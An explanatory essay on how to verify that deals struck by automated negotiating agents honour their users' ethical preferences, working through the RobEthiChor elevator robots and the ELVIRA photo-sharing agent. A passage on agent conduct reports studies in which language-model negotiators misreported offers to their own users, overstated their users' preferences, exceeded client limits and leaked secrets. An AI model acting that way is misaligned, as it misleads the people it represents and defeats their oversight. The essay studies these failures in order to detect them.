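# Checking whether an agreement reached by software agents satisfies the ethical preferences of the people they represent

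## What is being checked, and what makes an observation evidence

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that builds programs to bargain with one another. Each program, called an agent, acts for a person, called the stakeholder. The agent makes and answers offers and accepts or refuses a deal, often while the stakeholder is doing something else. Researchers have built agents to negotiate which of two robots takes an elevator first, which data a phone app may collect, when to hold a meeting and the price of a second-hand bicycle.

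The people represented by software agents have ethical preferences as well as self-interested ones. A driver looking for parking at a hospital may think that whoever has the sicker passenger should get the nearest space, even if her own passenger then has to walk further. Once her agent and another driver's have agreed who gets the space, we should be able to check whether the agreement honours her view. But "honours" can mean several things, and evidence that an agreement honours her view in one sense can be useless for showing that it does in another.

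### How software agents bargain

Most systems use alternating offers, in which two agents take turns proposing terms until one accepts the other's offer, one walks away or time runs out. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents play seven such games, including selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and dividing food, water and firewood between two campers.

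To compare offers, an agent needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible agreement, with higher numbers for agreements the stakeholder prefers. For the campers, the function multiplies the quantity of each item by its value to that camper and adds the results. If a camper values a unit of food at 5 points and a unit of firewood at 3, a share of three units of food and one of firewood scores 18.

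The agent also needs to know the fallback, which is what happens if the talks fail. In the games that Pan and colleagues ran, both sides got nothing. In other settings a standing rule applies, such as first come, first served. The fallback normally sets the lowest acceptable value, the score below which the agent should refuse a deal because the stakeholder would be better off without one. A stakeholder can raise this minimum or attach conditions to it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives each agent two thresholds. In a dispute over a bill, for example, the agent might accept any refund of $180 or more, refuse anything below $145, and have to ask before accepting an amount in between.

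### What makes a preference ethical

An ethical preference is a stakeholder's view of how competing claims should be treated, and it may favour someone else's interest over the stakeholder's own. A utility function can represent such a preference as easily as a selfish one. For example, a driver's agent can assign a higher utility to the agreement that gives another car the nearer parking space. So nobody can check these agreements by looking at who got the better outcome, because a driver who loses the space may have wanted the other car to have it.

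Engineers in this field use a distinction between hard and soft ethics that the philosopher Luciano Floridi drew in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). He defines hard ethics as the moral argument that makes or shapes the law. His examples are the opposition to apartheid and the Icelandic legislation that requires employers to prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics concerns what one ought to do beyond complying with existing regulation. Floridi was writing about the conduct of governments and companies. He thought soft ethics was appropriate only where the regulation was already morally decent, and that it had to stay within the limits of human rights as well as the law.

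*Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, 2023) adapts Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics for machines. It defines hard ethics as the rules that higher authorities lay down and that people, in principle, commonly accept, and soft ethics as the user's own ethical preferences. This helps with design because engineers can fix the hard ethics in advance and leave the soft ethics open to negotiation. But it differs somewhat from Floridi's idea, in which a company can be wrong about what it ought to do beyond the law. In the paper's version, a stakeholder's soft ethics can't be wrong, because the stakeholder's own view is the standard. An agreement that satisfies both stakeholders in this sense fits their views, whether or not those views are good.

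In the hospital car park example, two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, compete for the nearest space. Each car holds its passenger's ethical profile, a list of principles in order of importance, and the cars trade offers while obeying traffic law. The principles are soft constraints, so none of them can rule out an outcome. If every option violates some principle, the car picks the option that violates the least important ones. If the cars find no agreement that satisfies both profiles, they fall back on hard ethics alone.

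A ranked list of principles does not by itself determine which offer is best. Suppose a passenger ranks urgency first, honesty second and courtesy to earlier arrivals third. One offer respects only urgency, and another respects honesty and courtesy. Memon and colleagues describe a "more qualitative" tactic, which would keep the top principle and select the first offer, and a "more quantitative" tactic, which would keep as many principles as possible and select the second. Because both tactics use the same profile, anyone checking the result also needs to know which tactic was used and consider whether the passenger would have chosen it.

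### From preference to consequence

Between what a stakeholder holds and what finally happens to them lies a chain:

actual preference → elicited answer → encoded preference → agent's conduct → agreement → consequences

The elicited answer is what the stakeholder says or does when a system tries to learn the preference, such as questionnaire responses, a set of grades or a record of past choices. The encoded preference is the form the agent uses, which may be grades, rules, a utility function or a written prompt. Each arrow represents a separate claim, which can be false even if the others are true.

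The driver may answer carelessly, or answer differently next week, which makes it unclear what she actually prefers. Her answer may be "the sicker person first, unless it's a close call", while the form may accept only a grade from 1 to 5. The agent may ignore the grade, or respect it but get its deal by lying. Finally, an agreement that is good as written may turn out badly in the car park. The design of Memon and colleagues scores tasks by their predicted outcomes, and those predictions can be wrong. If each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 59% chance of holding.

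People often confuse conformance, which means that the agreement fits the encoded preference, with fidelity, which means that the encoded preference fits the person's actual one. A car that yields the space exactly as its profile dictates conforms perfectly, but if the profile belongs to someone else or came from a badly worded form, this doesn't show that the agreement satisfies the passenger's preferences. Fidelity without conformance is also possible, as when an agent has an accurate encoding but ignores it and accepts the first offer it gets.

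Some papers state how far their claims extend. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that negotiates from soft-ethics profiles. The paper claims correct results for preferences "as graded by users" and lists the lack of profiles from real people as a limit on its findings.

Conduct needs its own place in the chain because a deal can look fine even when the agent behaved badly in reaching it. Liu tested 17 language models as negotiators for simulated clients in disputes over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. The models reached 13,755 agreements. In 48% of them, the agent had broken at least one of three duties to its client: to stay within the client's limit, to act only with the client's authority and to keep the client's secrets. Of those agreements, 29% still left the client better off than the limit required, so a check of the price alone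 would have passed them. Models that closed more deals tended to be more faithful to their clients (the rank correlation was 0.90), so the rate of agreement is useful for choosing a model, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular agreement was reached properly. Liu's clients were simulated, the other side followed a script harsher than today's real counterparts, and the largest commercial models were absent. The 48% therefore does not carry over to agents in general, but an agent can still breach its duties and reach a deal that looks fine, whatever the exact figure.

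Pan and colleagues found other ways that agents' conduct can go wrong. Some agents told their own user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Some presented a user's mild preference as a fixed limit, a tactic the paper calls preference hardening. Hardening is a particular worry for ethical preferences. A stakeholder who would rather not wait, but would give way to someone ill, may appear to the other side as someone who gives way to nobody. Even if the final terms suit her, she might object strongly to what her agent said in her name.

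### Five meanings of "satisfies"

Even within conformance, people who write that an agreement "satisfies" a preference may mean any of five things. A small invented case separates them.

Ana and Ben live in the same building and share a delivery robot. Ana's groceries and Ben's prescription are waiting in the lobby. Each person has an agent that scores possible agreements from 0 to 10 by how well they treat the two claims to the robot. Ana and Ben have both said that a 6 is satisfactory, and that their agents may settle for less if the result still beats the fallback. Ana also has a firm rule that she will not take money for giving way to someone who is ill.

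| Possible agreement | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries first | 4 | 3 |
| Prescription first | 6 | 7 |
| Combined trip, both 20 minutes late | 9 | 5 |
| Prescription first, and Ben pays Ana £5 | 10 | 6 |
| Fallback: the robot stays put and each fetches their own | 3 | 4 |

The agents settle on the combined trip.

In the weakest sense, an agreement satisfies a stakeholder if it breaks no firm rule. The combined trip passes for both stakeholders. The paid agreement fails because it breaks Ana's rule, yet it has the highest total in the table because her utility function counts the £5 in its favour and doesn't include the rule. A checker who only added up scores would have recommended the one outcome she had ruled out. Where the whole profile consists of soft constraints, as in the hospital design, this sense applies only to the common rules.

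"Satisfies" can also mean that the agreement reaches a threshold, here the 6 that both stakeholders named. Ana's score of 9 meets it, but Ben's 5 does not. The test is unreliable if the threshold is wrong, and people who can confidently rank four outcomes may have little idea where "satisfactory" begins on a ten-point scale.

"Satisfies" can also mean that the agreement is better than the fallback for each person. The combined trip is better for both, by 9 to 3 and 5 to 4. Negotiation researchers like this standard because it explains why a rational party would sign. But it can be very easy to meet. If the fallback had been for the robot to return both parcels to the sender, nearly any agreement would have passed.

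A more demanding claim is that the agreement is the best available. For a single stakeholder, this means the highest-scoring agreement that the other side would also accept, which is close to the rule the cars in the hospital design use to choose an offer. With the paid agreement excluded, the combined trip is the best Ana could get, but not the best Ben could get, since Ana would also have accepted "prescription first", which he scores at 7. To give a single verdict for both of them, the checker needs a way to combine their scores, and different methods can rank the agreements differently. Adding the scores puts the combined trip ahead, 14 to 13. Economists' standard alternative, due to John Nash, is to multiply each side's gain over the fallback, which gives (9 − 3) × (5 − 4) = 6 for the combined trip and (6 − 3) × (7 − 4) = 9 for "prescription first". Nash's rule has the advantage of not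 requiring one of Ana's points to be worth the same as one of Ben's, but using it is still a moral choice about how to weigh two people, which neither Ana nor Ben made.

In the last meaning, endorsement, the stakeholder sees the agreement and approves of it. Suppose Ben approves of the combined trip because he had expected a longer wait, even though it failed two of the computed tests for him. Ana does not approve, although the trip passed all four tests for her. She had not pictured a sick man waiting twenty minutes for his medicine so that her vegetables could share the ride. Her encoding may have given too much weight to equal treatment, which would be a failure of fidelity. She may instead have learned something from seeing the case, or changed her mind. Her refusal alone does not show which of these happened.

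None of the five covers Carla on the fifth floor, who had booked the robot for half past six and now gets it late. She is a third party: the agreement affects her, but no agent represents her. If Ana cares about the neighbours, Carla's claim counts in the scores, but only with the weight Ana gives it. Common rules about bookings, where they exist, might protect her. Otherwise the agreement can pass every test for both stakeholders and still leave Carla worse off, so her position needs a separate check, against the common rules or her own preferences. Designers often leave this check out. Memon and colleagues state that RobEthiChor handles two robots and their two users and does not consider third parties.

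### How much an observation proves

Suppose a company reports that 80% of its users approved of the agreements that its agents had reached. Whether this is good evidence depends on a figure missing from the report, namely how often users approve of bad agreements. The likelihood ratio puts the two together. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false:

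likelihood ratio = P(observation | claim true) ÷ P(observation | claim false)

A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the observation by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose people approve 80% of satisfactory agreements and 70% of unsatisfactory ones, because approving is easy and the deal is already done. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.14. With 100 agreements of each kind, 80 of the 150 approved agreements are satisfactory, so approval raises the chance that an agreement is satisfactory from 50% to 53%. Disapproval is slightly stronger evidence. People disapprove of 20 satisfactory agreements and 30 unsatisfactory ones, a ratio of 0.67, which lowers the chance to 40%. If people still approved 80% of satisfactory agreements but only 10% of unsatisfactory ones, the ratio for approval would be 8, and an approval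 would raise the chance to 89%.

Ten answers from Ana about the same delivery are not independent, so repeating the question adds less evidence than ten independent observations would. If ten approvals at 1.14 each were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 3.8.

The denominator is harder to estimate because it requires agreements that are known to be bad on some other ground. An experimenter can create them deliberately, for instance by mixing a few deals that break Ana's own rule with the real ones and counting how many of the rule-breaking deals she approves. Studies that collect approval without this comparison leave the ratio unknown.

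An agent's conduct also affects the ratio. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, a language model played the user, who had to consent before a deal closed but could not see the agents' messages to each other. The user therefore had to rely on the agent's own account. An agent that reports $48 as $52 will get approval for bad deals, which raises the denominator and pushes the ratio towards 1. The size of the payout was no better as a guide to conduct. Misconduct in those experiments was uncorrelated with payout, so a good price had a ratio of roughly 1 as evidence that the agent had behaved properly.

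A ratio always applies to an observation and a claim together, because the same observation can be strong evidence for one claim and useless for another. Suppose an auditor reruns the negotiation from Ana's and Ben's stored scores and gets the combined trip again. If a rerun matches 99% of the time when the agents followed their encodings and 1% of the time when they did not, the match has a ratio of 99 in favour of conformance. Its ratio for fidelity is 1, because the rerun starts from the stored scores and would match just as often if Ana had never held the view they encode.

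## Two robots and one elevator: recomputing the result from the stored profile

The most direct way to check an agreement is to apply the agents' rule to the stored preferences again and see whether it gives the same result. RobEthiChor is a good system to try this on because its rule fits on one line. Memon and colleagues posted the design as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2026, along with the code and the experimental data. Anyone can recompute their worked example by hand. One of the printed figures doesn't match the table of grades, but correcting it doesn't change the result.

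### How the robots decide who goes first

Two robots are each taking a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, and both need an elevator that holds only one wheelchair and one robot. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly, and his flight is about to board.

Each passenger has filled in an ethical profile on a phone app. The profile lists dispositions, which here are tendencies to give way to particular kinds of people, and the passenger grades each one from 1 to 5 by importance. The grades can differ from place to place. Passengers also tick the conditions that apply to them, such as "injured", and each condition activates a disposition. These are Alice's grades:

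| Condition | Disposition it activates | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | Give precedence to elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured | Give precedence to injured people | 3 | 4 |
| Boarding emergency | Give precedence to people in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| Pet owner | Give precedence to people travelling with a pet | 2 | – |
| Reduced oxygen | Give precedence to people with serious medical conditions | – | 3 |

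The robots take turns making offers. In each offer, a robot proposes that its passenger take the elevator first and gives some of the passenger's conditions as reasons. The first offer discloses one condition, the next discloses two, and so on, so that passengers reveal no more about their health than they have to, and the robots never share the grades.

A robot that receives an offer works out two totals, both from its own passenger's grades:

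utility of the offer = (grades for the sender's disclosed conditions) − (grades for the receiver's own conditions)

If the result is above zero, the receiver yields; otherwise, it refuses and makes its own offer. Two conditions that activate the same disposition count once, and a grade counts as negative if the task would go against the disposition. The elevator example needs neither rule. If both robots have disclosed everything and neither has yielded, the negotiation ends and a default rule applies, such as first come, first served.

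So Alice's robot gives up the elevator only if Bob's known claims outweigh hers under the grades she assigned. If she had graded everyone else's troubles above her own, her robot would yield to almost anyone.

### Recomputing the elevator decision

Bob's robot starts by disclosing that Bob is elderly. In the airport column, Alice grades precedence for elderly people at 2 and precedence for injured people at 3. The utility is 2 − 3 = −1, so her robot refuses.

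Both the preprint and the journal version of the paper give 2 − 4 = −2 for this step. The 4 most likely comes from the hospital column. It could also include an anxiety grade of 1, because the paper lists Alice's conditions here as injury and flight anxiety, and that grade would bring her total to 4. But the table has no row for flight anxiety, an earlier passage lists crowd anxiety instead, and the paper elsewhere puts her airport total at 3. The published grades therefore support 2 − 3 = −1.

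Alice's robot replies by disclosing her injury, and Bob's robot refuses. Nobody can recompute this refusal from the table, which contains only Alice's grades. Bob's robot then adds the boarding emergency to its offer, and the two ways of counting Alice's claims give the following results:

| Bob's disclosed conditions | Alice's own total is 3 | Alice's own total is 4 | Alice's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
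| Elderly | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 4 = −2 | refuses |
| Elderly, boarding emergency | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | yields |

The slip doesn't change the result here, because Bob takes the elevator first either way, but it could matter in another case. If flight anxiety had a row in the table and Alice had graded it 4, her own total would be 7, the utility would be zero and her robot would keep the elevator. Anyone who finds a discrepancy like this should compare it with the margin of the decision to judge whether it matters.

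Recomputing Alice's side requires her grades, her conditions and the conditions that Bob's robot disclosed, but not Bob's grades. An auditor could therefore confirm that Alice's robot was right to yield without opening Bob's profile.

The robots destroy the exchanged offers when the negotiation ends and the passengers' information when the trip ends. This is a sensible way to protect health data, but it means Alice could not have the decision checked the next day. To allow later checks, a system would have to keep a record of the accepted offer and the grades in force at the time, perhaps on each passenger's own phone.

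That record should also identify the version of the profile. In the worked example, Alice yields. In the evaluation in Memon and colleagues' journal version, two invented passengers, also called Alice and Bob, reach no agreement at the airport. An auditor who reran the elevator decision with the airport Alice's profile would wrongly flag the agreement.

A rerun also doesn't check whether the ticked conditions are true. The robots can compare "boarding emergency" with the flight details on a boarding card, but they have to take the passenger's word for "injured". If Bob had lied about a condition, the recomputed result would still match the original.

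### Why 360 runs make 90 cases

One worked example is weak evidence that the program follows the profiles in general. For a broader test, Memon and colleagues invented ten personas using 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions (the journal version's limitations section still gives the preprint's figure of 12 dispositions). Each of the 45 possible pairs negotiated in an airport and in a hospital.

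For every pair in each place, one researcher worked out by hand who should win, or whether there should be no agreement, and a second researcher checked these answers independently. These expected answers are called the ground truth. The team then ran each negotiation four times on two small wheeled robots, and all 360 runs matched the ground truth. The robots reached agreement in 140 of 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of 180 hospital runs (73.3%).

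Every pair produced the same result in all four of its runs, which shows that the outcome didn't depend on which robot served whom or on chance variations in the wireless network. The later runs only repeat the first run's arithmetic, though, so they don't further test whether the program reaches the right answer for a given pair of profiles. For that test there are 90 distinct cases, with agreement in 35 of the 45 airport pairs and 33 of the 45 hospital pairs.

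A perfect score on 90 cases is weaker evidence than one on 360. If 360 independent cases produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.8%. With 90 cases, that limit rises to about 3.3%. Even 3.3% is optimistic, because the same ten personas recur throughout, each in nine pairs per place, and the researchers invented them instead of sampling them from the people who might use such a robot.

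The ground truth has a more serious limitation, which more cases would not remove. The researchers worked out the expected results from the personas' profiles and conditions, the same inputs the robots used. Their check could catch a reversed sign, a grade read from the wrong column or a condition the program failed to apply, but not a bad choice of rule. If adding up grades misrepresents how people weigh claims, a researcher who added them up by hand would have made the same mistake, and the results would still have matched perfectly.

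The journal version adds that the results align with the personas' written descriptions. This is a slightly harder test, since a description might conflict with the grades, but a conflict was unlikely because the same team wrote the descriptions and assigned the grades.

The full match is therefore good evidence of conformance but no evidence of fidelity. Memon and colleagues note the lack of real users' profiles and acknowledge that their own grades may be biased. They plan experiments with people, like those other researchers have already run on phone permissions.

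A high or low rate of agreement is weak evidence of the system's quality. Two personas that each consider their own claim stronger should not agree, and the ground truth correctly predicted this in 22 of the 90 cases. More generous personas would have raised the rate with no change to the software. Grades also run only from 1 to 5, so ties are common, and a tie counts as a refusal. Memon and colleagues note that this narrow range may have reduced the number of agreements.

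### Whose preferences the result satisfies

RobEthiChor is meant to reach agreements that satisfy the ethical preferences of everyone involved, but its acceptance rule only guarantees that the result fits the profile of the person whose robot yields. Before yielding, that robot compares the two sets of claims using its own passenger's grades. The rule doesn't check whether the winner thinks they should have won, and a robot doesn't score its offers against its own passenger's profile before sending them.

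This can go wrong if the grades in the elevator example are different. In this version, Alice is injured, Bob is elderly, and neither has any other condition. Alice grades precedence for elderly people at 4 and for injured people at 2, while Bob grades them the other way around, so each thinks the other should go first.

If Bob's robot makes the first offer, Alice's robot computes 4 − 2 = 2 and yields at once. Bob gets the elevator, even though his own grades favor giving it to Alice by the same margin. His robot never checked this against his profile because it never received an offer.

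A checker can find such cases by doing the sum twice, once with each passenger's grades and with all conditions disclosed. If all the grades involved count as positive, there are four possibilities:

| Would Alice yield to Bob? | Would Bob yield to Alice? | Who goes first | Whose profile the result fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Bob | Both |
| No | Yes | Alice | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Whoever's robot first discloses enough | Only the one who yields |
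| No | No | Whoever the default rule favours | Only the winner, ties aside |

An agreement satisfies both people only when exactly one of them would yield. The published totals don't show how many of the 68 agreements came from such pairs and how many came from pairs in which both would have yielded. Anyone could count them from the team's data, and the count would measure satisfaction better than the rate of agreement does.

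The last row covers the 22 cases that ended without agreement. The default rule decides these cases, and the system never scores the default against anyone's profile. Under first come, first served, the later arrival has to wait, although their own grades would have given them the elevator except in a tie. No rule can avoid this, since both people want to go first and only one can.

Still, the choice of default matters ethically. One passenger may regard queueing as the fairest way to settle a dispute, while another may think it unfair to people who move slowly. The profile has no place to record either view, so nobody can test whether an agreement is better for both passengers than the default. For Alice, yielding to Bob has a utility of 4 over going first herself. How it compares with first come, first served depends on who arrived first and on what she thinks of queues, and her profile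 records neither.

### What adding up grades assumes

When Alice gives emergencies a 5 and injuries a 3, she indicates that emergencies matter more, but not how much more. Memon and colleagues define a profile as an ordering of dispositions, but their utility function adds the grades as if they were measured quantities. Adding them treats the step from 2 to 3 as worth the same as the step from 4 to 5, and two claims of grade 3 as outweighing one claim of grade 5, since 3 + 3 = 6.

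One way to test whether a result depends on this assumption is to replace the grades with other numbers in the same order and repeat the calculation. For instance, if each grade counts twice as much as the one below it, grades 1 to 5 become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The two claims of grade 3 are now worth 4 + 4 = 8, and the single claim worth 16 outweighs them. Two claims of grade 4, which outweigh a grade 5 on the original scale (8 to 5), only tie with it on the new one (16 to 16). The order of Alice's priorities is the same on both scales. If changing the scale changes who gets the elevator, the result depends on a choice of numbers that the designers made for her.

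The elevator example passes this test. On the doubling scale, Bob's claims total 2 + 16 = 18 against Alice's 4, so her robot still yields. It would yield on any scale of positive numbers that keeps the same order, because Bob's emergency alone outranks Alice's injury and his age only adds to his total.

We can check whether a result holds on every such scale by counting, for each grade from 5 down to 1, how many claims each person has at that grade or above. If one person is ahead or level at every grade, and ahead at least once, that person wins on every scale. Bob has one claim at 5 and Alice has none. At 3 and above they have one each, and at 2 and above Bob leads by two to one. He is never behind, so he wins on every such scale. If one person instead had two claims of grade 3 and the other had one of grade 5, the winner would depend on the scale, because the single claim is ahead at grade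 5 and the pair is ahead at grade 3 and above.

A result that fails this test may still be right, because Alice may well think that two moderate troubles outweigh one serious trouble. Her grades don't show whether she does, so someone has to ask her. The earlier car park design by Memon and colleagues left this question open by allowing a choice of tactics. Besides the qualitative and quantitative tactics, it suggested a third, which allows a principle to be violated only after all the less important ones have been. RobEthiChor's utility function instead uses addition for every user.

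Because the grades are added, the result also depends on how finely the form divides people's troubles. Suppose it had separate dispositions for people who are injured, people who cannot walk far and people in pain, and Alice graded each at 3. All three would apply to her, so her total would rise from 3 to 9 even though her leg was no worse, and her robot would refuse Bob, whose total is 7. An auditor can check for this by merging dispositions that describe the same trouble and seeing whether the winner changes.

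### Tests that need no answer key

Working out expected results by hand takes time, which is one reason to stop at 90. Metamorphic testing, a software testing method, avoids this work. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect without needing to know the right output for either input.

The most natural change is to swap which robot makes the first offer. Neither passenger has said that whoever goes first should win, so the swap should not affect the result. Memon and colleagues tested this, and every pair gave the same result whichever side started.

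How impressive this is depends on the pair. If at most one passenger would ever yield, the order of offers cannot matter as long as all the grades count as positive, because a robot that refuses the full list of the other side's claims will also refuse any part of it. Order matters only when both passengers would yield and both robots disclose enough in the same round, because the robot that started then makes its offer first. The invented Alice and Bob who each want to give way are such a pair, so the one whose robot starts takes the elevator.

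Both of those results follow the rule correctly, so comparing them with answers worked out from the same rule would find nothing wrong, but the swap exposes a defect in the rule itself. The experiments found no problems, which means that none of the 90 cases was of this kind. Such cases may not be rare among real people, who quite often insist that the other person go first.

Other tests work the same way. If two passengers have identical profiles and conditions, every full comparison is zero and there should be no agreement. If Alice, who isn't elderly, raises her grade for precedence to elderly people, her robot should never become less willing to yield to Bob. If the two passengers exchange robots, the elevator should go to the same person as before.

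A computer can apply these tests to thousands of randomly generated profiles. Memon and colleagues had already generated suitable profiles to measure their system's speed. They ran 4,000 negotiations between random users with up to 300 dispositions each, including some between identical users, but reported only how long the negotiations took. Checking the outcomes as well would have tested far more cases than the 45 pairs.

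These tests cannot replace the hand-built ground truth. A broken program that always ended in "no agreement" would pass them all, but it would fail the comparison with the expected results within the first few pairs.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a precise model of it, has a given property in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody runs.

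A computer could check every case in a very small version of RobEthiChor. Five dispositions with five possible grades each make 3,125 profiles, and five true-or-false conditions make 32 combinations per passenger. Whether Alice's robot yields to a fully disclosed claim depends on her profile and both passengers' conditions, which gives 3.2 million cases, few enough for a laptop to check easily. The evaluation used 17 dispositions, which make about 763 billion profiles even before counting conditions, so a proof at that size has to cover all the profiles at once instead of checking them one by one.

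Memon and colleagues do give a short argument of this type for one property, that the negotiation always ends. Each robot has a finite list of offers, each round uses one up, and a robot quits once both lists are exhausted. This holds for any two profiles. The guarantee is useful, but the robots could still stop at a result that suits nobody.

Proofs about the ethics of a decision date back to *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, which Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues published in 2016. According to Memon and colleagues, its framework encodes ethical principles as rules ranked by importance, in a form that allows proofs about the system's choices. The car park design took its soft constraints from this framework.

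In 2021, Dennis, Fisher and other colleagues extended the approach to systems whose ethical reasoning changes with the situation. They added logical conditions that determine when a system switches from one ethical theory to another, for example from a utilitarian to a Kantian one, and verified the resulting behaviour in a smart home scenario. RobEthiChor has to switch between airport and hospital grades, and a similar proof could establish that a robot in an airport never uses the hospital column. That mistake seems to have produced the 4 in the worked example.

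More recent work checks rules for problems before any system acts on them. Yaman and colleagues (2025) study how to specify and verify SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) requirements. According to Memon and colleagues, this line of research includes methods for finding conflicts and other logical relationships between rules. For example, Alice might write "always let an injured person go first" and "always let the person with the earliest flight go first". Each rule is reasonable alone, but they conflict when an injured passenger and one with an earlier flight both need the elevator. An automated check can find this conflict before it happens.

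In all this work, the rules come from designers or groups of stakeholders, not from the person the robot serves. Nobody has yet formally verified RobEthiChor's negotiation. Memon and colleagues list this as future work in the 2026 version, and think it will require a more structured language than graded phrases like "give precedence to elderly people".

Suppose someone proved that Alice's robot yields whenever Bob's disclosed claims outweigh hers according to her stored grades. This would be much stronger than 90 successful cases, since it would rule out any exception in the verified model. It would not show that the code running on the robot matches the model, or that the robot's information about Bob is true. The proof would also take the grades as premises, so it would hold even if Alice's brother had filled in her profile.

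Conflict detection is a partial exception to this. If two of Alice's rules contradict each other in some situation, no agreement can satisfy both, and at least one of them does not express what she would want there. A logic check can detect this problem in the encoding without further information about Alice, but finding out which rule to change requires asking her.

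## Group photos: scoring an agreement by the moral values it promotes

The elevator rule checks a result only against the profile of the person who yields. ELVIRA, an agent for deciding who may see a group photo, scores every option for everyone in the picture and adds up the scores.

On most social networks, whoever uploads a photo chooses its audience. The others in the photo can remove their name tags or ask for it to be taken down, but by then people may have seen it. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) proposed giving each person in the photo an agent, so that the agents could agree on an audience before the photo is posted. Mosca and Such revised the scoring and ran a larger evaluation in *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022). The agents in this early work exchange numbers instead of arguing in words as language-model agents do.

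### How the agents score an audience

A sharing policy sets how many links in the network may separate a viewer from the people in the photo, and how close each link must be. The agents consider each person's preferred policy plus one compromise that nobody proposed. Every agent calculates two numbers for each policy.

The first is utility. Each person counts for their closeness divided by their distance, so someone with closeness 4 who is two links away counts for 2. People the user wanted to include add to the total if they can see the photo and subtract from it if they can't. Unwanted viewers add or subtract depending on whether the user minds sharing more widely than planned.

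The second number measures how well the audience fits the user's moral values. Mosca and Such took these from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges human values along four broad directions. They gave each direction a meaning for photos:

| Value | Meaning for photos | An audience promotes it if |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Everyone compromises equally | it is nobody's first choice |
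| Conservation | Everyone's privacy is safe | it is the most private option |
| Self-transcendence | Other people are happy | it is another person's choice |
| Self-enhancement | The user gets their way | it is the user's own choice, or brings them more utility |

To find out how a user ranks the four, ELVIRA uses Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes 21 people and asks how similar the user is to each. Promoting the user's top value earns 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1, and demoting a value costs the same number. As with the robots' grades, the designers chose the size of these steps. Each agent then computes:

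score = utility × value points

The uploader's agent adds up everyone's scores and recommends the audience with the highest total.

Mosca and Such suggest that users could fill in the questionnaire when they sign up and update it every few years, because people's value rankings are fairly stable. This would save effort, but half of the encoding would then come from answers unrelated to photos.

### Which values each audience promotes

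In the 2022 paper's worked example, Alice uploads a photo of herself, Bob and Charlie. Alice would show it to people within two links, with closeness of at least 2. Bob wants one link and closeness 3, and Charlie wants three links and closeness 4. The compromise is two links and closeness 3. From Alice's side, the options compare as follows, with 0 for a value that Mosca and Such list as neither promoted nor demoted:

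| Audience | Openness to change | Conservation | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | − | 0 | − | + |
| Bob's choice | − | + | + | − |
| Compromise | + | + | 0 | + |

Charlie's choice, like Bob's, demotes openness and promotes self-transcendence for Alice because it is someone else's first choice. The compromise gets points for conservation because it is more restrictive than what Alice wanted. Its plus for self-enhancement is harder to follow, since it leaves out two people Alice wanted to include and adds nobody, yet one version of the explanation written for her includes the phrase "you would get your way".

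Suppose Alice ranks openness first, then self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The compromise earns 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points, her own choice earns −4 + 3 − 1 = −2, and Bob's choice earns −4 − 3 + 2 + 1 = −4. Of these three audiences, the compromise earns the most value points however her questionnaire answers rank the four values. It never earns fewer than 6, while Bob's choice never earns more than 4 and her own never more than 1.

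This depends on the unexpected plus sign. If it were a minus sign and Alice ranked the values in the order self-transcendence, conservation, openness and self-enhancement, the compromise and Bob's choice would tie at 4 points each.

After the agents multiply by utility and add the three people's scores, the compromise has the highest total, 31.5, so ELVIRA recommends it. Alice's own choice has a total of −35.

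### When giving way on principle scores badly

Multiplying the two numbers causes problems when either is negative. Under the 2021 formula, an audience that gave Alice negative utility and went against her values got a positive score, because the product of two negatives is positive. Mosca and Such fixed this in 2022 by making the score negative when both numbers are negative.

The revised formula still gives the same score to an Alice who would gladly give way to Bob and an Alice who would resent it. Suppose Bob's choice would reduce Alice's utility by 5 units. If she ranks self-transcendence first, conservation second and self-enhancement last, the choice receives 4 value points, and her score is −5 × 4 = −20. If she has the first ranking above, with openness and self-enhancement at the top, the choice receives −4 points, and the revised formula also gives −20. The 2021 formula would even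 have given the resentful Alice +20.

Because the score multiplies utility by value points, a better fit with the user's values lowers the score whenever utility is negative and the value points are positive. This is a serious flaw in a system meant to represent ethical preferences, because it affects people who accept a personal loss for the sake of a principle. A metamorphic test that raises the value points, keeps utility fixed, and checks that the score never falls would reveal the flaw, but recomputing the scores would not. Adding the two numbers would pass this test, though someone would then have to decide how much utility a value point is worth.

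### Testing an agent on the score it maximises

Mosca and Such compared ELVIRA with three other methods. One picks the audience with the most total utility, another picks the one with the most total value points, and the third copies Facebook by using the uploader's choice. In one set of simulations, they took the links between users from three parts of the real Facebook network, with 769 to 4,039 users each, and set the preferences, values and closeness of the relationships at random. They generated 500 conflicts on each network.

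The 2022 paper reports these average effect sizes, which measure the gap between two methods relative to how much the results vary. A positive number means ELVIRA did better.

| ELVIRA compared with | Utility | Value points |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-based method | −0.29 | +1.09 |
| Value-based method | +0.32 | −0.38 |
| Uploader's choice | +0.35 | +1.60 |

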